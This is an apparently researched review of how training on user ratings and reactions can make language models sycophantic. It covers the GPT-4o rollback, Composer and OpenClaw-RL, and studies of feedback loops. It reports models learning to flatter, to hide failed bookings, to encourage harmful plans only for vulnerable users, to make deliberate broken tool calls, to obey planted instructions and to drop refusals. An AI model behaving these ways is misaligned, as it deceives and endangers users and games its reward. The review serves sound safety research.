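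OpenAI established that the updated model was more sycophantic, meaning that it agreed with people or praised them when it shouldn't have. The model also validated doubts, fueled anger and urged people to act on impulse. OpenAI was much less sure about the cause. Its "early assessment" was that each change in the update had looked good on its own, but together they may have caused the problem. It believed that the changes had weakened its main reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy, and that user ratings had "likely" amplified the shift. Memory made sycophancy worse in some cases, but OpenAI had no evidence of a broad effect.

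An invented example shows how an extra signal could do this. Suppose someone shares a bad business plan. The main signal scores honest criticism 0.8 and gushing praise 0.6, while the signal based on user ratings scores them 0.5 and 0.9. If the ratings signal makes up 20% of the total score, criticism wins by 0.74 to 0.66. If it makes up 40%, praise wins by 0.72 to 0.68, even though the main signal still favors criticism.

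OpenAI published neither the real weights nor a comparison with a model trained without the new signal, so outsiders can't tell how much the ratings contributed. It also isn't entirely clear whether OpenAI was using them for the first time. *GPT 4o Sycophancy Post Mortem* quotes Ryan Lowe, a former OpenAI researcher, who understood this to be the first time the company had added a reward based on thumbs data and considered any use of thumbs-ups risky. But OpenAI said in its April statement that such ratings were a normal part of how it teaches its models, so it may have used them in some other way before.

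### Why the tests missed it

GPT-4o generally did well on OpenAI's automated tests, but none of the tests the company required before a release measured sycophancy. OpenAI also tried the model on a small number of users, who seemed to like it, judging by their thumbs ratings, side-by-side preferences and usage patterns. If users give flattery a thumbs-up, a more flattering model will look like an improvement in those ratings.

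Some of OpenAI's expert testers noticed that the model felt slightly off, and some were concerned about its tone and style. None explicitly flagged sycophancy, although the company had been discussing that risk for a while. OpenAI released the update anyway because users had responded well, and later called this the wrong decision.

The rollout began on Thursday, 24 April, and finished the next day. By Sunday something was clearly wrong, and late that night OpenAI tried to limit the damage by changing the system prompt, the standing instructions given to the model before each conversation. On Monday it began restoring the previous version, which took about 24 hours.

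Afterwards, OpenAI said it would add sycophancy tests to its release process and let problems with a model's behavior block a launch even when its metrics looked good. It also planned to let volunteers try some models early and to give more weight to users' long-term satisfaction, but it did not promise to stop training on user ratings.

### How much can ratings explain?

Ratings are probably not the main source of sycophancy in general. *Don't Blame The Preferences* (Yang, Zehr and colleagues, 2026) tested three small open models after each stage of training, using three measures of sycophancy. After fine-tuning on example replies, the models already had at least 92% of the sycophancy they would have after preference tuning. Preference tuning increased it in only four of nine comparisons, by an average of 4.2 percentage points. This doesn't rule out OpenAI's explanation, because none of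 the comparisons isolated the effect of adding live user ratings to the training of a finished model.

Meta ran an experiment that comes closer. In *Reinforcement Learning from User Feedback*, Han, Chen and colleagues (2025) trained a reward model to predict which replies from Meta's chatbot would get a heart from the user. Users gave hearts to about 0.1% of replies, often warm messages that ended a conversation. The researchers then trained three versions of a 70-billion-parameter Llama model that differed only in how much the predicted hearts counted in training, and gave each version at least a million prompts from real users.

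The version with the most weight on hearts received 28% more of them than the version with none. It was also more cheerful, asked about half as many follow-up questions, and wrote "bye" in 2.8% of its replies instead of 0.72%. In one conversation, it kept saying goodbye to someone typing gibberish. Its helpfulness score fell by 16%. Han and colleagues didn't measure sycophancy, but they found that the reward model was bad at telling true answers from false ones and sometimes penalized proper refusals. Their experiment is good evidence that ratings can change a model's manner with all users. But a hostile user can do little with a heart except withhold it, whereas a thumbs-down lets them punish a particular reply.

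Ordinary people seem to dislike being contradicted. In *Mind the Accuracy-Approval Gap* (Naveed and Fain, 2026), 200 people discussed politics with a version of GPT-5.4-mini and another 198 got its feedback on their emails. One of the four versions had instructions to put accuracy first, two had instructions to flatter, and one had no special instructions. In a separate test where a simulated user kept pushing for a wrong answer, the accurate version was right 82% of the time, the default version 60%, and the more flattering version 9%. Yet the participants found the accurate version less respectful and less satisfying than the other three.

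Participants didn't rate the flatterers any higher than the default version, which was already quite sycophantic. With about 50 people per version in each study, a small difference could have gone unnoticed. Still, it looks as if people penalize disagreement more than they reward extra flattery. Naveed and Fain didn't train a model on the ratings, so they can't say how much such ratings would change one.

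### Training a model to please simulated users

The GPT-4o update changed several things at once. *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception When Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback* (Williams, Carroll et al., 2024) isolated the effect of ratings by training only on them. Its main model was Llama 3 8B, which Meta had already trained to be safe. The model talked to simulated users, who rated the conversations. The researchers used KTO to make highly rated behavior more likely, then repeated the process with the updated model.

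They used four settings, each of which gave the model something to gain from behaving badly:

| Setting | What earned good ratings | What the model learned |
|---|---|---|
| Therapy | Supporting a wish to take drugs, steal or hurt someone | To encourage the user |
| Booking a trip | Hiding that the booking tool had failed | To claim success or talk the user out of the trip |
| Advice on a risky choice | Getting the user to try it and enjoy it | To leave out the dangers |
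| Politics | Agreeing with the user | To endorse even extreme views |

The harmful behavior appeared within a few rounds of training. It also appeared in Google's Gemma 2 models, including a version with 27 billion weights.

At first every simulated user rewarded bad behavior, which is unrealistic, especially for therapy. The researchers therefore repeated the therapy experiment with a mixed population. Most users rewarded good advice and had background descriptions that presented them as independent. The rest rewarded encouragement and had descriptions that suggested they were gullible or relied too much on the chatbot. Even when only 2% of users belonged to the second group, the model learned to encourage their harmful plans while giving everyone else appropriate advice. It could do this even when those users weren't described as gullible, as long as something distinguished the two groups.

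Ratings from the other 98% of users couldn't offset those from this small group, because they rewarded good advice to independent people, not to vulnerable ones. The result resembles a backdoor triggered by a type of person. Williams and colleagues point out that a user could deliberately use ratings to train a model to behave harmfully only toward people who share that user's profile.

Standard tests did little to reveal the problem. Even when all users rewarded bad behavior, the trained models often scored about the same as the original model on tests of sycophancy and toxicity. When only 2% of users did, there was no difference in scores.

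The main weakness of the study is that the researchers decided what the simulated users would reward. They admit that the risky-choice setting in particular is unrealistic. The experiment shows that a model can learn through training to find and exploit a small group of users who reward harmful replies. It does not measure how many real users reward such replies, or how strongly. It also did not reproduce what happened with GPT-4o, which OpenAI described as a general change in the model's manner.

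### Safety training and filtering

Williams and colleagues tried to prevent the damage in two ways. First, they added examples of safe and unsafe replies from public collections to the training data. Even when these examples made up 75% of the data, they did little to reduce the harmful behavior in therapy conversations. The examples did improve the model's scores on the standard tests, which made it look safer than it was.

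Then they had another model, GPT-4o mini, remove conversations in which the chatbot had behaved harmfully. This often helped, but no version of the filter worked best in every setting. In the booking setting, filtering led the model to stop lying about failed bookings and instead discourage people from traveling, for instance by bringing up the weather in New York, which was less dishonest but harder to spot.

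In the booking and risky-choice conversations, the filter often missed the harmful examples. In therapy and politics, it removed most of the bad examples, but the model learned to behave badly from the borderline ones that remained. A filter that catches obvious groveling could similarly leave in mildly deferential replies for the model to learn from, because many of them would look like good manners.

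### What angry ratings would teach

Some people berate a model because it disagrees with them. If they also give a thumbs-down when the model disagrees and a thumbs-up when it backs down, their ratings reward deference rather than aggression, since few people who are angry about being corrected would prefer a hostile reply.

A formula that Shapira, Benadè and Procaccia (2026), in *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy*, use makes this easier to see. Under ideal conditions, training on a reward changes the probability of each reply y as follows:

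$$p_{\text{new}}(y) \propto p_{\text{old}}(y)\, e^{k\,r(y)}$$

where r is the reward and k is the strength of the training. Suppose a user insists on something false, k is 0.5, and the model responds in one of three ways (all the figures are invented):

| Response | Before training | Reward from the angry user | After training |
|---|---|---|---|
| Polite correction | 70% | −1 | 47% |
| Giving in | 29% | +1 | 53% |
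| Insult | 1% | −1 | 0.7% |

Even if this user enjoyed insults and also gave them a reward of +1, the probability of an insult would rise to only 1.8%. Today's assistants rarely insult anyone, so users have few insults to reward, but many assistants give in. A model that gave in 1% of the time would be much safer, since the same ratings would raise that to only about 2.7%. Someone who gave every reply a thumbs-down would not change the result of this calculation, because all three probabilities would shrink by the same factor.

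This is an inference, because no published study seems to have trained a model on hostile users' ratings and checked whether it became more deferential or more aggressive. BlenderBot 3x doesn't settle the question, because Meta discarded the good-rated replies from any user who had sent something unsafe. Its logs also cast some doubt on the premise, since its hostile users rated replies fairly honestly and apparently weren't just rewarding submission.

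*From Preference Data to Personalization* (Bhattacharjee, Sheynin and colleagues, 2026) provides the best available evidence on such ratings. It uses votes from Chatbot Arena, a website where people compare two replies to their own messages, to measure the gap between how often the more agreeable reply won and how often the less agreeable one did. Overall, the gap was only 8.6 percentage points. When the user had made a valid claim, it was 21.8 points if the user seemed closed to disagreement and 13.4 if the user seemed open to it. For unverifiable claims, the gaps were 17.2 and 5.3 points, respectively.

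This fits the idea that people who resist correction reward agreement more, but it isn't strong support. Agreeing with a valid claim is right, and people who are closed to disagreement aren't necessarily abusive. The pattern for unverifiable claims was absent or slightly reversed in the two other collections of votes they examined, and they didn't train a model on any of these votes.

Even before anyone rates the replies, models give in more to users who are closed to disagreement. Bhattacharjee and colleagues tested 14 models on claims that didn't deserve agreement. On average, the models went along with 34% of the claims when the user was closed to disagreement, compared with 14% when the user was open to it. With closed users, Gemini 2.5 Pro gave in 70% of the time and Claude 4.6 Opus 0.1%. Hostility may not have caused the gap between closed and open users, since two AI judges agreed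 that it was present in only a fifth of the sampled messages that were supposed to contain it.

Anthropic's *How people ask Claude for personal guidance* (2026) reports a similar pattern in real use. Claude was sycophantic in 18% of conversations where people pushed back and 9% of those where they didn't. Part of this gap may come from the measurement, because one sign of sycophancy was failing to hold a position under challenge, which can only happen if someone challenges it. Both results describe a temporary effect within a conversation, but they suggest that logs of people arguing with a model contain plenty of deferential replies that ratings could reinforce.

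It is also unclear whether this deference would spread to polite users. Hostility is an obvious cue, and the experiments with abusive logs and with simulated therapy both suggest that a model can learn to treat one kind of person differently, so it might learn to give in only to hostile users. Deference would spread more easily if the reward model learned that corrections are generally unpopular, since it would then penalize them in calm conversations too. Ordinary users who dislike being corrected would reinforce that pattern.

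Shapira and colleagues suspect that having people rate replies to their own messages, as is usual, makes this worse, because raters tend to reward replies that share their misconceptions. They haven't tested this, but if true, it would be a reason to have someone else judge an argument between a model and an angry user. They also suggest subtracting a penalty from the reward when a reply agrees with a false claim. They proved that the right penalty would keep training from increasing sycophancy while changing the result as little as possible, provided the developer can reliably detect such agreement.

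Using an AI judge instead of users doesn't necessarily solve the problem. Bhattacharjee and colleagues had Claude write scoring rules for values such as supportiveness and social harmony, and the rules for social harmony rewarded avoiding corrections even when the user had the facts wrong. They picked 20 values whose rules tended to lead judges to favor sycophantic replies, then trained small Llama models on those rules. These models wrongly agreed with users 39.9% of the time, compared with 36.9% for models trained on rules that favored the opposite values.

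To train Claude to defer less to users, Anthropic identified the ways people pressed it until it gave in, such as criticizing its first assessment or flooding it with one-sided detail, and built artificial conversations about relationships that included them. Claude wrote two replies to each conversation, and another copy of Claude graded them against Anthropic's written principles. Anthropic then tested the new model, Opus 4.7, by having it continue real conversations in which earlier versions had been sycophantic. Opus 4.7 was sycophantic half as often as Opus 4.6 on relationship questions, and it also improved on other subjects. Anthropic had changed other parts of the training too, so it couldn't say how much of the improvement came from the artificial conversations.

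## Systems that retrain on how users react

Several developers now train models on what users do after a reply, such as keeping the model's work, repeating a request or complaining. The software company Cursor can retrain its model this way several times a day. None of the developers' reports includes a test with hostile users, but they show that a small fault in the scoring can change how a model behaves with everyone, even when the users behave well.

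### Composer's five-hour cycle

Cursor makes a code editor, and Composer is a model in it that edits files and runs commands on a programmer's instructions. Developers usually train coding models in simulated projects. It is much easier to simulate the computer than the person giving the instructions, so Cursor also trains Composer on real use. In March 2026, Jackson, Trapani and colleagues, in *Improving Composer through real-time RL*, explained how this works (RL is reinforcement learning, which makes behavior that scores well more likely):

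1. People use the current version of Composer, and the editor records how they respond to its work.
2. Cursor gathers billions of words of these interactions and turns the responses into scores.
3. It adjusts the model's weights to fit the scores.
4. It runs the new version through a set of tests, including its own CursorBench, to check that nothing has become much worse.
5. If the results are good, it releases the new version and starts again.

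A cycle takes about five hours, so nearly all the scores are for the version being trained. Older data would make training harder and more likely to push a behavior past the point where it helps.

In live comparisons, the training improved Composer 1.5 slightly. Its edits stayed in the code 2.28% more often, users sent 3.13% fewer dissatisfied follow-ups, and it responded 10.3% faster. Cursor didn't publish the baseline rates.

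Whether an edit lasts is a fairly trustworthy signal because it is harder to fake than a dissatisfied message. A saboteur would have to keep bad code or delete good code, though they could do this in a throwaway project.

Cursor first used this method on Tab, which suggests a programmer's next change while they type. Behdin, Roice and Mesbahi (2026), in *Position*, report that Tab handles over 400 million requests a day and each cycle takes one and a half to two hours. After the training, Tab made 21% fewer suggestions, and people accepted them at a 28% higher rate. The training made Tab less likely to make suggestions to users in general, which in this case was an improvement.

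### Two faults in the reward

Composer also developed two unwanted behaviors. The first involved tool calls, the formatted requests a model sends to read a file or run a command. Cursor originally discarded training examples with invalid calls, so those examples never received a bad score. Composer then learned to send invalid calls on tasks it was likely to fail, which Cursor described as deliberate.

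The model learned to make broken calls even though its trainers discarded those examples. This is probably because each genuine attempt that failed made genuine attempts at such tasks less likely, so some other behavior had to become more likely, and training never made broken calls less likely. Cursor fixed this by keeping the broken calls in the training data and scoring them as failures.

The second, subtler habit Composer learned was to put off risky edits by asking the user to clarify the request. Part of its score depended on the edits it made, so asking a question, which contains no code, let it avoid losing points for a bad edit. Cursor wants Composer to ask when a request is ambiguous, but because of a quirk in the reward, the incentive to ask never reversed. Without a correction, the rate of edits would have kept dropping steeply. Cursor noticed the decline because it was monitoring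 how often Composer made edits, and it changed the reward to stabilize the rate. It hasn't published the old or new reward formula.

The scoring rule, rather than anything unusual about the users, changed Composer's disposition by making it more cautious in general.

Hostile users could change a model's behavior the same way. Suppose an edit that lasts earns 1 point, an edit the user rejects earns −1, and a question earns 0. (Cursor's real rule was evidently more complicated.) An edit with a 60% chance of lasting earns 0.2 points on average, so editing scores better than asking. If a fifth of users rejected every edit out of spite, the edit's chance of lasting would fall to 48% and its average score to −0.04. Asking would then score better, and the model would learn to ask everyone, including users who would have been happy with the edit.

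Jackson and colleagues argue that live training makes such tricks harder to get away with. A model that cheats in a simulation gets a higher score, but real users notice that their work isn't getting done, so each trick becomes a kind of bug report. This argument is plausible for broken tool calls but less convincing for polite questions, which users may tolerate for a long time. It also assumes that users complain only when something is wrong.

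### Turning a reply into a score and a hint

Programmers can react to Composer by keeping or undoing its code, but people using a general assistant mostly react in words. *OpenClaw-RL*, published by Wang and colleagues in March 2026, uses a judge model to interpret these reactions. The system trains the model behind OpenClaw, an open-source assistant that works with the files on the user's computer.

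The judge receives the assistant's reply and either the user's next message or a tool's output, whichever came next. It votes +1 if the task seems to have progressed, for instance because the user said thanks or moved on. It votes −1 if the user asked for a correction, repeated the request or wanted the work redone, and 0 if the reaction is unclear. Its instructions explicitly count a request for a change as negative feedback.

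The judge also decides whether the reaction contains advice that would have improved the reply. If so, it writes a hint of one to three sentences. The trainer then compares the model's probabilities with and without the hint. At each position in the reply, it takes the four words the model had considered most likely and calculates for each

$$A = \text{clip}\left(\log \frac{p(\text{word} \mid \text{request, hint})}{p(\text{word} \mid \text{request})},\, -1,\, 1\right)$$

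Training makes a word more likely if A is positive and less likely if A is negative, with less weight on words the model rarely uses. The clip keeps A between −1 and 1, so a word that the hint makes 50 times more likely counts the same as one it makes about 2.7 times more likely. Wang and colleagues added this limit because a few extreme values could otherwise destabilize training.

The judge also writes three hints, and the system uses the one that changes the model's likely words the least. This makes an extreme hint less likely to be used, but all three hints come from the same message, so it doesn't help when the whole message is misleading.

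The scores and hints complement each other. Most replies have a score, but it applies equally to every word, good or bad. Hints are rarer but can show which words were wrong.

### An abusive reply, worked through

Suppose a user asks OpenClaw to summarize a report, and it guesses the contents from the file's name. The user writes, "Useless, you should have checked the file first." The judge should vote −1, because this is a correction. It should also write a hint such as "Open the file before summarizing it", since its instructions call for a concrete hint the model can act on. The hint makes the model more likely to open the file, so training makes it more likely to do so next time without the hint.

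The correction survives and the insult disappears. A user who made the same complaint politely would have the same effect. These are the results one would expect from the judge's written instructions, though a real judge won't always follow them:

| What the user does next | Score | Hint |
|---|---|---|
| "You should have checked the file first" | −1 | Open the file first |
| "Useless, you should have checked the file first" | −1 | Open the file first |
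| "Useless" | −1 | None |
| "Thanks", after a successful jailbreak | +1 | None |
| Leaves without replying | None | None |

For people who are rude but right, this is about as good as one could hope. But the judge can't reliably check whether a complaint is true, which matters more than its tone. Its prompt contains only the assistant's reply and the reaction to it, without the original request or the earlier steps. If OpenClaw had already opened the file one step before, the judge would have little chance of detecting that. It would still vote −1, and its hint would tell the model to do something it had already done.

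An insult with no explanation is also a poor training signal, because training on it makes the whole reply less likely without showing what should replace it. Meta found that BlenderBot often became incoherent when training only made its unsafe replies less likely.

The judge's instructions also make no exception for proper refusals, so a user who repeats a dangerous request after the model refuses it counts as giving negative feedback. Complaints of this kind biased Peng and colleagues' reward model against refusing.

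Praise can be just as misleading. *User Feedback in Human-LLM Dialogues* found that, in two public collections of chatbot logs, the messages that led to positive feedback were slightly more toxic than random ones. Perhaps people are especially grateful when a model agrees to write something they expected it to refuse, but the difference could have other causes.

### When the insult stays in the hint

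Kleine Buening and colleagues use the user's whole message as the hint and label it as a future message that should guide the answer. No judge summarizes the complaint first, so a word like "useless" stays in the hint.

This could make a temporary reaction permanent. Models often become apologetic or withdrawn when someone abuses them. If reading the insult in advance has a similar effect, the method trains the model to react that way even without the hint, which is absent when it answers real users. A polite person asking the same question would then get an apologetic or withdrawn reply. Nobody seems to have tested this, and the label may lead the model to treat the message as advice and ignore its tone.

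When the user's next message had nothing to do with the model's reply, such as a multiplication problem after a draft email, the method produced almost no change. An insult that doesn't say what was wrong with the reply might have a similarly weak effect, though the effect could be larger because the insult is at least about the reply.

Kleine Buening and colleagues also trained Qwen3-8B on about 14,000 randomly chosen WildChat conversations. Its score rose from 49.3 to 50.7 on AlpacaEval and fell from 14.0 to 13.4 on hard math and coding tasks. Any hostility in the sample did no serious damage to the model's abilities. The researchers didn't check whether its manner had changed.

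Developers can also write the hints themselves. Cursor's *Introducing Composer 2.5* describes using short hints to train a later version of Composer in areas ranging from coding style to communication. In its example, the model calls a tool that doesn't exist and the hint is a list of the available tools, so a user's anger can't affect a hint like that.

### How Meta screens complaints

Meta has trained chat models on users' live reactions in Instagram, WhatsApp and Messenger. *CharacterFlywheel* (2026) describes 15 generations of these models, which the company refined partly on real users' conversations and judged by engagement. Seven of the eight new models it tested between July 2024 and April 2025 increased engagement over the baseline, with gains of up to 19.4% on a measure of engagement depth. As with XiaoIce, a user who keeps coming back to abuse the chatbot could score as well on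 an engagement measure as a satisfied one.

In September 2025, Jin and colleagues, also at Meta, trained a model more selectively, using rewrites of replies that users had complained about. About 27% of the user messages in their WildChat data asked for another attempt and gave some feedback on the last one, while only 1.25% were positive.

Jin and colleagues first screened the users. They kept people with at least three conversations, to have enough material to infer their preferences, and dropped those with more than 100, who were often running automated scripts. They also dropped conversations of more than ten turns and used a language model to pick out the users who gave meaningful feedback. The length limit probably removed some of the worst abuse, since in the logs that Zeng and colleagues studied, insults became more common as conversations went on.

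The rewriting prompt instructs the model to follow safety and ethical guidelines "even if the user suggests otherwise" and not to mention the feedback in the new reply. A reward model then filters out rewrites that score below the original. Further rules remove pairs in which the original was very short or very poor, or in which the two scores are far apart.

In this comparison, however, the reward model also receives a summary of the user's preferences, which another model has written from their past messages. If those messages show that the user wants the assistant to agree with them, a rewrite that gives in could score higher than an original that was right. The screen is therefore weakest against users who consistently want something bad.

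The same summary is part of each training example, but this didn't limit what the model learned to users with similar tastes. An AI judge preferred the trained model's replies to ChatGPT's original ones 54.9% of the time when the model had a summary of the user, and 52.0% when it had none. Before training, the figure without a summary was 32.5%. Most of the improvement carried over to conversations where the model knew nothing about the user's history, and a bad habit might well do the same.

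Blunt complaints can be useful even if they don't contain the answer. In another experiment, simulated users told the model only which step of a math solution was wrong. Training on the rewritten solutions raised the model's average score on four reasoning tests from 26.5% to 31.8%. A developer who discarded every curt or irritable message would lose this kind of feedback.

Jin and colleagues trained on a fixed set of old conversations, so they could inspect and filter the data before using it. They expect much larger gains from a model that keeps learning from its own users, but this approach would leave less time to inspect and filter the data.

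### What limits a hostile user's influence

Wang and colleagues acknowledge that misleading corrections or malicious instructions could poison a model that trains on them directly, and they call for stronger filtering. They didn't test such an attack. Their simulated users (a student, a teaching assistant and a teacher) were all cooperative and wanted answers in a certain style.

Their results do show how little feedback it takes to change a small model's habits. They counted how many sessions it took for the model's first reply to satisfy a user, before that user had mentioned any preference. When the three users shared one model, this took about 10 sessions on average. The teacher wanted warm comments on students' work. For one correct solution, the model originally wrote only "Correct answer: 189 hours." After training, it wrote five short paragraphs of praise, each ending in an emoji.

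A model's habits can also change back quickly. After a model had been trained with Kleine Buening and colleagues' method on only 50 interactions with a simulated user, an AI judge preferred its replies to the original model's more than 85% of the time. When the user's preferences reversed after 250 interactions, the model soon adapted. If a shared model learned this fast, its behavior would depend heavily on whoever had used it most recently.

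Large batches are the most obvious protection. OpenClaw-RL updates the model after every 16 scored replies, so one angry person who reacts to eight of them supplies half the data for that update. Cursor uses very large batches because individual reactions are noisy. If a batch contained a million replies, a user responsible for 100 of them would account for 0.01%.

But averaging only cancels reactions that differ from person to person. If 5% of all users punish a model for correcting them, they make up about 5% of a batch of any size. A large batch also doesn't help with an obscure subject like the made-up animal if nobody else is giving feedback on it.

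Limiting each user's contributions, as Bursztein recommends, may also improve the model. Jin and colleagues got consistently better results from training on data from 1,268 users than on a similar amount from 10. Peng and colleagues' reward model also improved when they increased the number of users tenfold without adding data.

Regression tests, which check whether a new version has become worse, stop a bad update only if they measure what went wrong. OpenAI's tests before the GPT-4o update didn't measure sycophancy. Cursor says it caught Composer's reluctance to edit through monitoring, not its test suite. Slow changes are especially easy to miss if each version is compared only with the one before it, so developers should also compare each new version with a much older one. OpenClaw-RL's published procedure has no regression tests, and new weights go straight into use.

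The strongest protection for other people is to train a separate copy for each user, which OpenClaw-RL also allows, because someone who abuses their own copy can't affect anyone else's. Learning is slower this way, taking an average of 15 sessions instead of 10 in the tests. Cursor is considering versions of Composer for particular organizations, where a few hostile employees could affect their colleagues but nobody outside.

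Training a separate copy of a model for each user doesn't protect that user, even if they are friendly. *Appreciation Teaches Unauthorized Execution* (Wang, Liu and colleagues, 2026) reports an independent test of OpenClaw-RL in which simulated users thanked three models for carrying out tasks described in files and messages. Afterward, the models were 3.0 to 39.3 percentage points more likely to obey instructions that a stranger had planted in files and messages.

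## What happens over repeated rounds of training

When a company retrains a chatbot on its logs, the new version writes the replies in the next batch of logs. If hostile users make one version slightly more submissive, the next version learns from slightly more submissive replies. The shift could grow with every round or it could level off, and experiments have produced both results. The outcome depends largely on how much of the training data comes from sources other than the logs, and on whether each new version starts from the original model or from the previous one.

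### When a shift levels off

In *Data Feedback Loops*, Taori and Hashimoto (2023) worked out a condition under which a shift stays bounded. Their example is a program that tags photos. In each round, people tag *m* new photos by hand and the program tags *k* others, and the next version trains on everything collected so far.

They assume that training is roughly faithful. If some share of the training data shows a bias, the share in the model's output differs from it by at most δ, and more data doesn't make this gap larger. They prove that the difference between the model's bias and that of the people then never exceeds

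$$\frac{m+k}{m}\,\delta$$

If *e* is the model's long-run excess over people, only a fraction k/(m+k) of the data carries that excess, and training adds at most δ. The largest possible *e* therefore satisfies e = e·k/(m+k) + δ, which gives e = δ(m+k)/m. If the program tags four photos for every one that people tag, the excess can reach five times δ.

The theorem isn't about hostile users, but it can accommodate a steady supply of them. Suppose a company trains each version of a chatbot on 10,000 conversations. People wrote the replies in 2,000 of them, and they gave in to a mistaken objection 2% of the time. The latest model wrote the other 8,000. The same number of hostile users turn up in every round, and their ratings push each new model one percentage point above its training data. (The figures are invented, and for simplicity each version trains only on the newest batch.) This is how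 often the chatbot would give in, with different shares of replies from people:

| Replies written by people | After 1 round | After 5 rounds | After 10 rounds | In the long run |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 3.0% | 3.9% | 4.0% | 4% |
| 20% | 3.0% | 5.4% | 6.5% | 7% |
| None | 3.0% | 7.0% | 12.0% | Keeps rising |

A constant flow of hostile messages therefore leads to a constant level of submission, as long as someone or something other than the model writes some of the replies it trains on. In an ordinary chatbot log, the model writes every reply, so the bottom row applies unless the company adds other data, as Meta did in its smaller BlenderBot experiments.

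Assuming a constant push is optimistic, because a model that gives in more often offers hostile users more replies to reward. Suppose their ratings multiply the rate by 1.5 each round instead of adding one point. The first round still takes the rate from 2% to 3%, so a developer who has measured only that round can't tell the two cases apart. If people write 20% of the replies, the rate reaches 9% after five rounds and 28% after ten. If they write half, it still levels off, at 6%. The rate keeps growing when the multiplier times the model's share of the replies is greater than one.

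### How faithful training is in practice

The size of δ depends partly on how a model chooses its answers. Taori and Hashimoto imagine photos of healthcare workers who could be either doctors or nurses, with two-thirds of the existing photos labeled "nurse". A model that always picks the more likely label will label everyone in the next batch a nurse. If that batch is as large as the existing collection, the share of nurses rises to 83%. A model that labels two-thirds of the batch "nurse" keeps the share at two-thirds.

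Real photos produced a similar spiral. For a set of activities that the data associated with women, people had labeled 70% of the subjects female. The first model labeled subjects female 90% of the time. After 16 rounds, the figure was 97% when models supplied 80% of the new labels and 95% when they supplied half.

Chatbots usually choose their words partly at random, weighted by probability, which puts them closer to the stable case. In another of the paper's experiments, GPT-2, a small language model from 2019, completed sentences taken from web pages. About 23% of the original completions were toxic. Each round added 1,000 original completions and 4,000 written by the model to the training data. When the model sampled its words, 14.5% of its completions were toxic both at the start and about a dozen rounds later. When it searched for the most probable completion, toxicity fell to 11.5%,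 but the average number of quotation marks in its text rose from 2.5 to 5.7.

So a steady supply of toxic text wasn't enough to make toxicity grow. But nobody was rating the completions, and Taori and Hashimoto assume that what people contribute stays the same over time. Real users respond to the chatbot they get. If a more submissive version attracted more bullying, the amount of hostile text coming in would grow, and the calculation above would be too optimistic.

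### Starting over or building on the last version

In *Iterative Finetuning is Mostly Idempotent*, Roe, Sanderson and colleagues (2026) studied the same question with newer models and with traits closer to a disposition. They gave open models one of seven traits, including sycophancy, contempt for humanity and a superstitious optimism about luck. Each model then answered questions about everyday dilemmas, and they trained the next version on its answers.

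When each new version was trained from the original model, the trait mostly held steady or faded. In a variant where the models wrote free-form documents instead of answers, the trait grew in only 12 of 270 runs. Roe and colleagues counted a trait as growing if it rose at least 15 points on a 100-point scale, measured in the fourth round or later.

Growth was also hard to reproduce. The researchers took a run in which sycophancy had grown and repeated it ten times from the same first sycophantic model, changing only the random numbers used in later rounds. Sycophancy grew in five of the repeats. When they retrained that first model as well, sycophancy grew in none. When a trait grew, the model often stopped making sense, and one superstitious model ended up writing little except lucky emojis.

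This is roughly what one would expect when a model trains on its own unselected replies, since the updates to its weights cancel out on average. With preference tuning, they no longer do. In another experiment, each round started from the previous version, and training favored that version's replies over the original model's. Superstitious optimism and a mystical, effusive tone grew round after round, reaching the top of the scale in some runs, while the replies usually remained coherent. When each round started from the original model instead, the growth mostly disappeared. In the one setup where it still occurred, it stopped after the second round.

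Roe and colleagues suggest limiting how many successive rounds of preference tuning a company runs. That would be hard for a system that updates as continuously as OpenClaw-RL. But their experiment also assumes unusually strong pressure, because the newest version's reply wins every comparison. Real users would presumably object before a chatbot became mystical. The study used small datasets and only 12 test questions per trait, and it included no hostile users.

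*Self-Consuming Generative Models with Adversarially Curated Data* (Wei and Zhang, 2025) studied hostile users, but with models that generate pictures rather than conversation. In each round, ordinary users picked the pictures they liked, hostile users reversed a fifth of the choices, and the next model trained on the selected pictures. When the reversals were random, the model still made a fair number of the pictures ordinary users preferred, although results varied between runs. When hostile users targeted the choices that mattered most, the model moved further from ordinary users' preferences each round. Adding real pictures to the training data pulled the output toward the mix in the real collection, but didn't bring it back to what ordinary users wanted.

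Scattered spite is therefore easier to survive than spite with a common direction, such as a shared dislike of being corrected.

### Harmless comments that wore down refusals

Training can make a model more willing to comply with harmful requests even when no hostile users are involved. In *Progressive Misalignment Can Emerge from Benign Recursive Self-Distillation*, Abdel Sadek, Di Gennaro and Yang (2026) trained two open models on the models' own answers to 20 harmful requests, such as how to build a bomb. The original models had refused or answered safely every time. By the end of training, the trained models complied with most harmful requests in a separate test.

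Self-distillation is the general name for the hint-based training that Kleine Buening and colleagues use, in which a model learns to answer without the hint as if it had seen it. For a request *x*, a hint *f* and an answer *y*, the loss in one version of the method is

$$L = \sum_t \text{KL}\big(p(\cdot \mid x, f, y_{<t})\;\|\;p(\cdot \mid x, y_{<t})\big)$$

Here y with the subscript <t is the part of the answer before word *t*. KL measures how much the probabilities with the hint differ from those without it, and it is zero when they are identical.

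In this version, the model writes the answer with the hint in its context. In the other, it writes the answer without the hint, which is added only when the probabilities are compared. In both versions, the model takes one small training step per answer, and the updated model then writes the next answer and supplies the next set of probabilities. The loss covers only the words of the answer, as with the usual mask.

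In each of the main experiments, the hint was always the same short phrase, either "Excellent", "I like Owls" or, as a control, "Do not help with my request". Abdel Sadek and colleagues then tested the models on SORRY-Bench, a set of 440 unsafe requests that included none of the 20. With "Excellent" in the model's context while it wrote, compliance rose from 31% to 97% for Qwen3 14B and from 26% to 94% for Phi-4 14B. "I like Owls" had a similar effect, raising Phi-4's compliance to as much as 89%. The control phrase lowered compliance or left it about the same.

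This took very little training. The Qwen3 model had gone through the 20 requests six times, or 120 steps, and Phi-4 only four times. Its scores on grade-school math and on following instructions had not dropped, so a developer who tested only those abilities would have missed the change.

However, the figures are closer to a worst case than an average, because the researchers reported the version of the model that had complied most on a separate set of test questions. They first discarded versions that produced too much nonsense, since with enough rounds the models' output broke down, for instance into repeating the hint.

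Repeated training on a changing model seems to be necessary for compliance to rise. Compliance fell slightly when the researchers fine-tuned the original models on their 20 safe answers, and it didn't rise when they kept using the original model to supply the hinted answers. Roe and colleagues found something similar with preference tuning, where a trait grew when each round built on the last but mostly didn't when each round started afresh.

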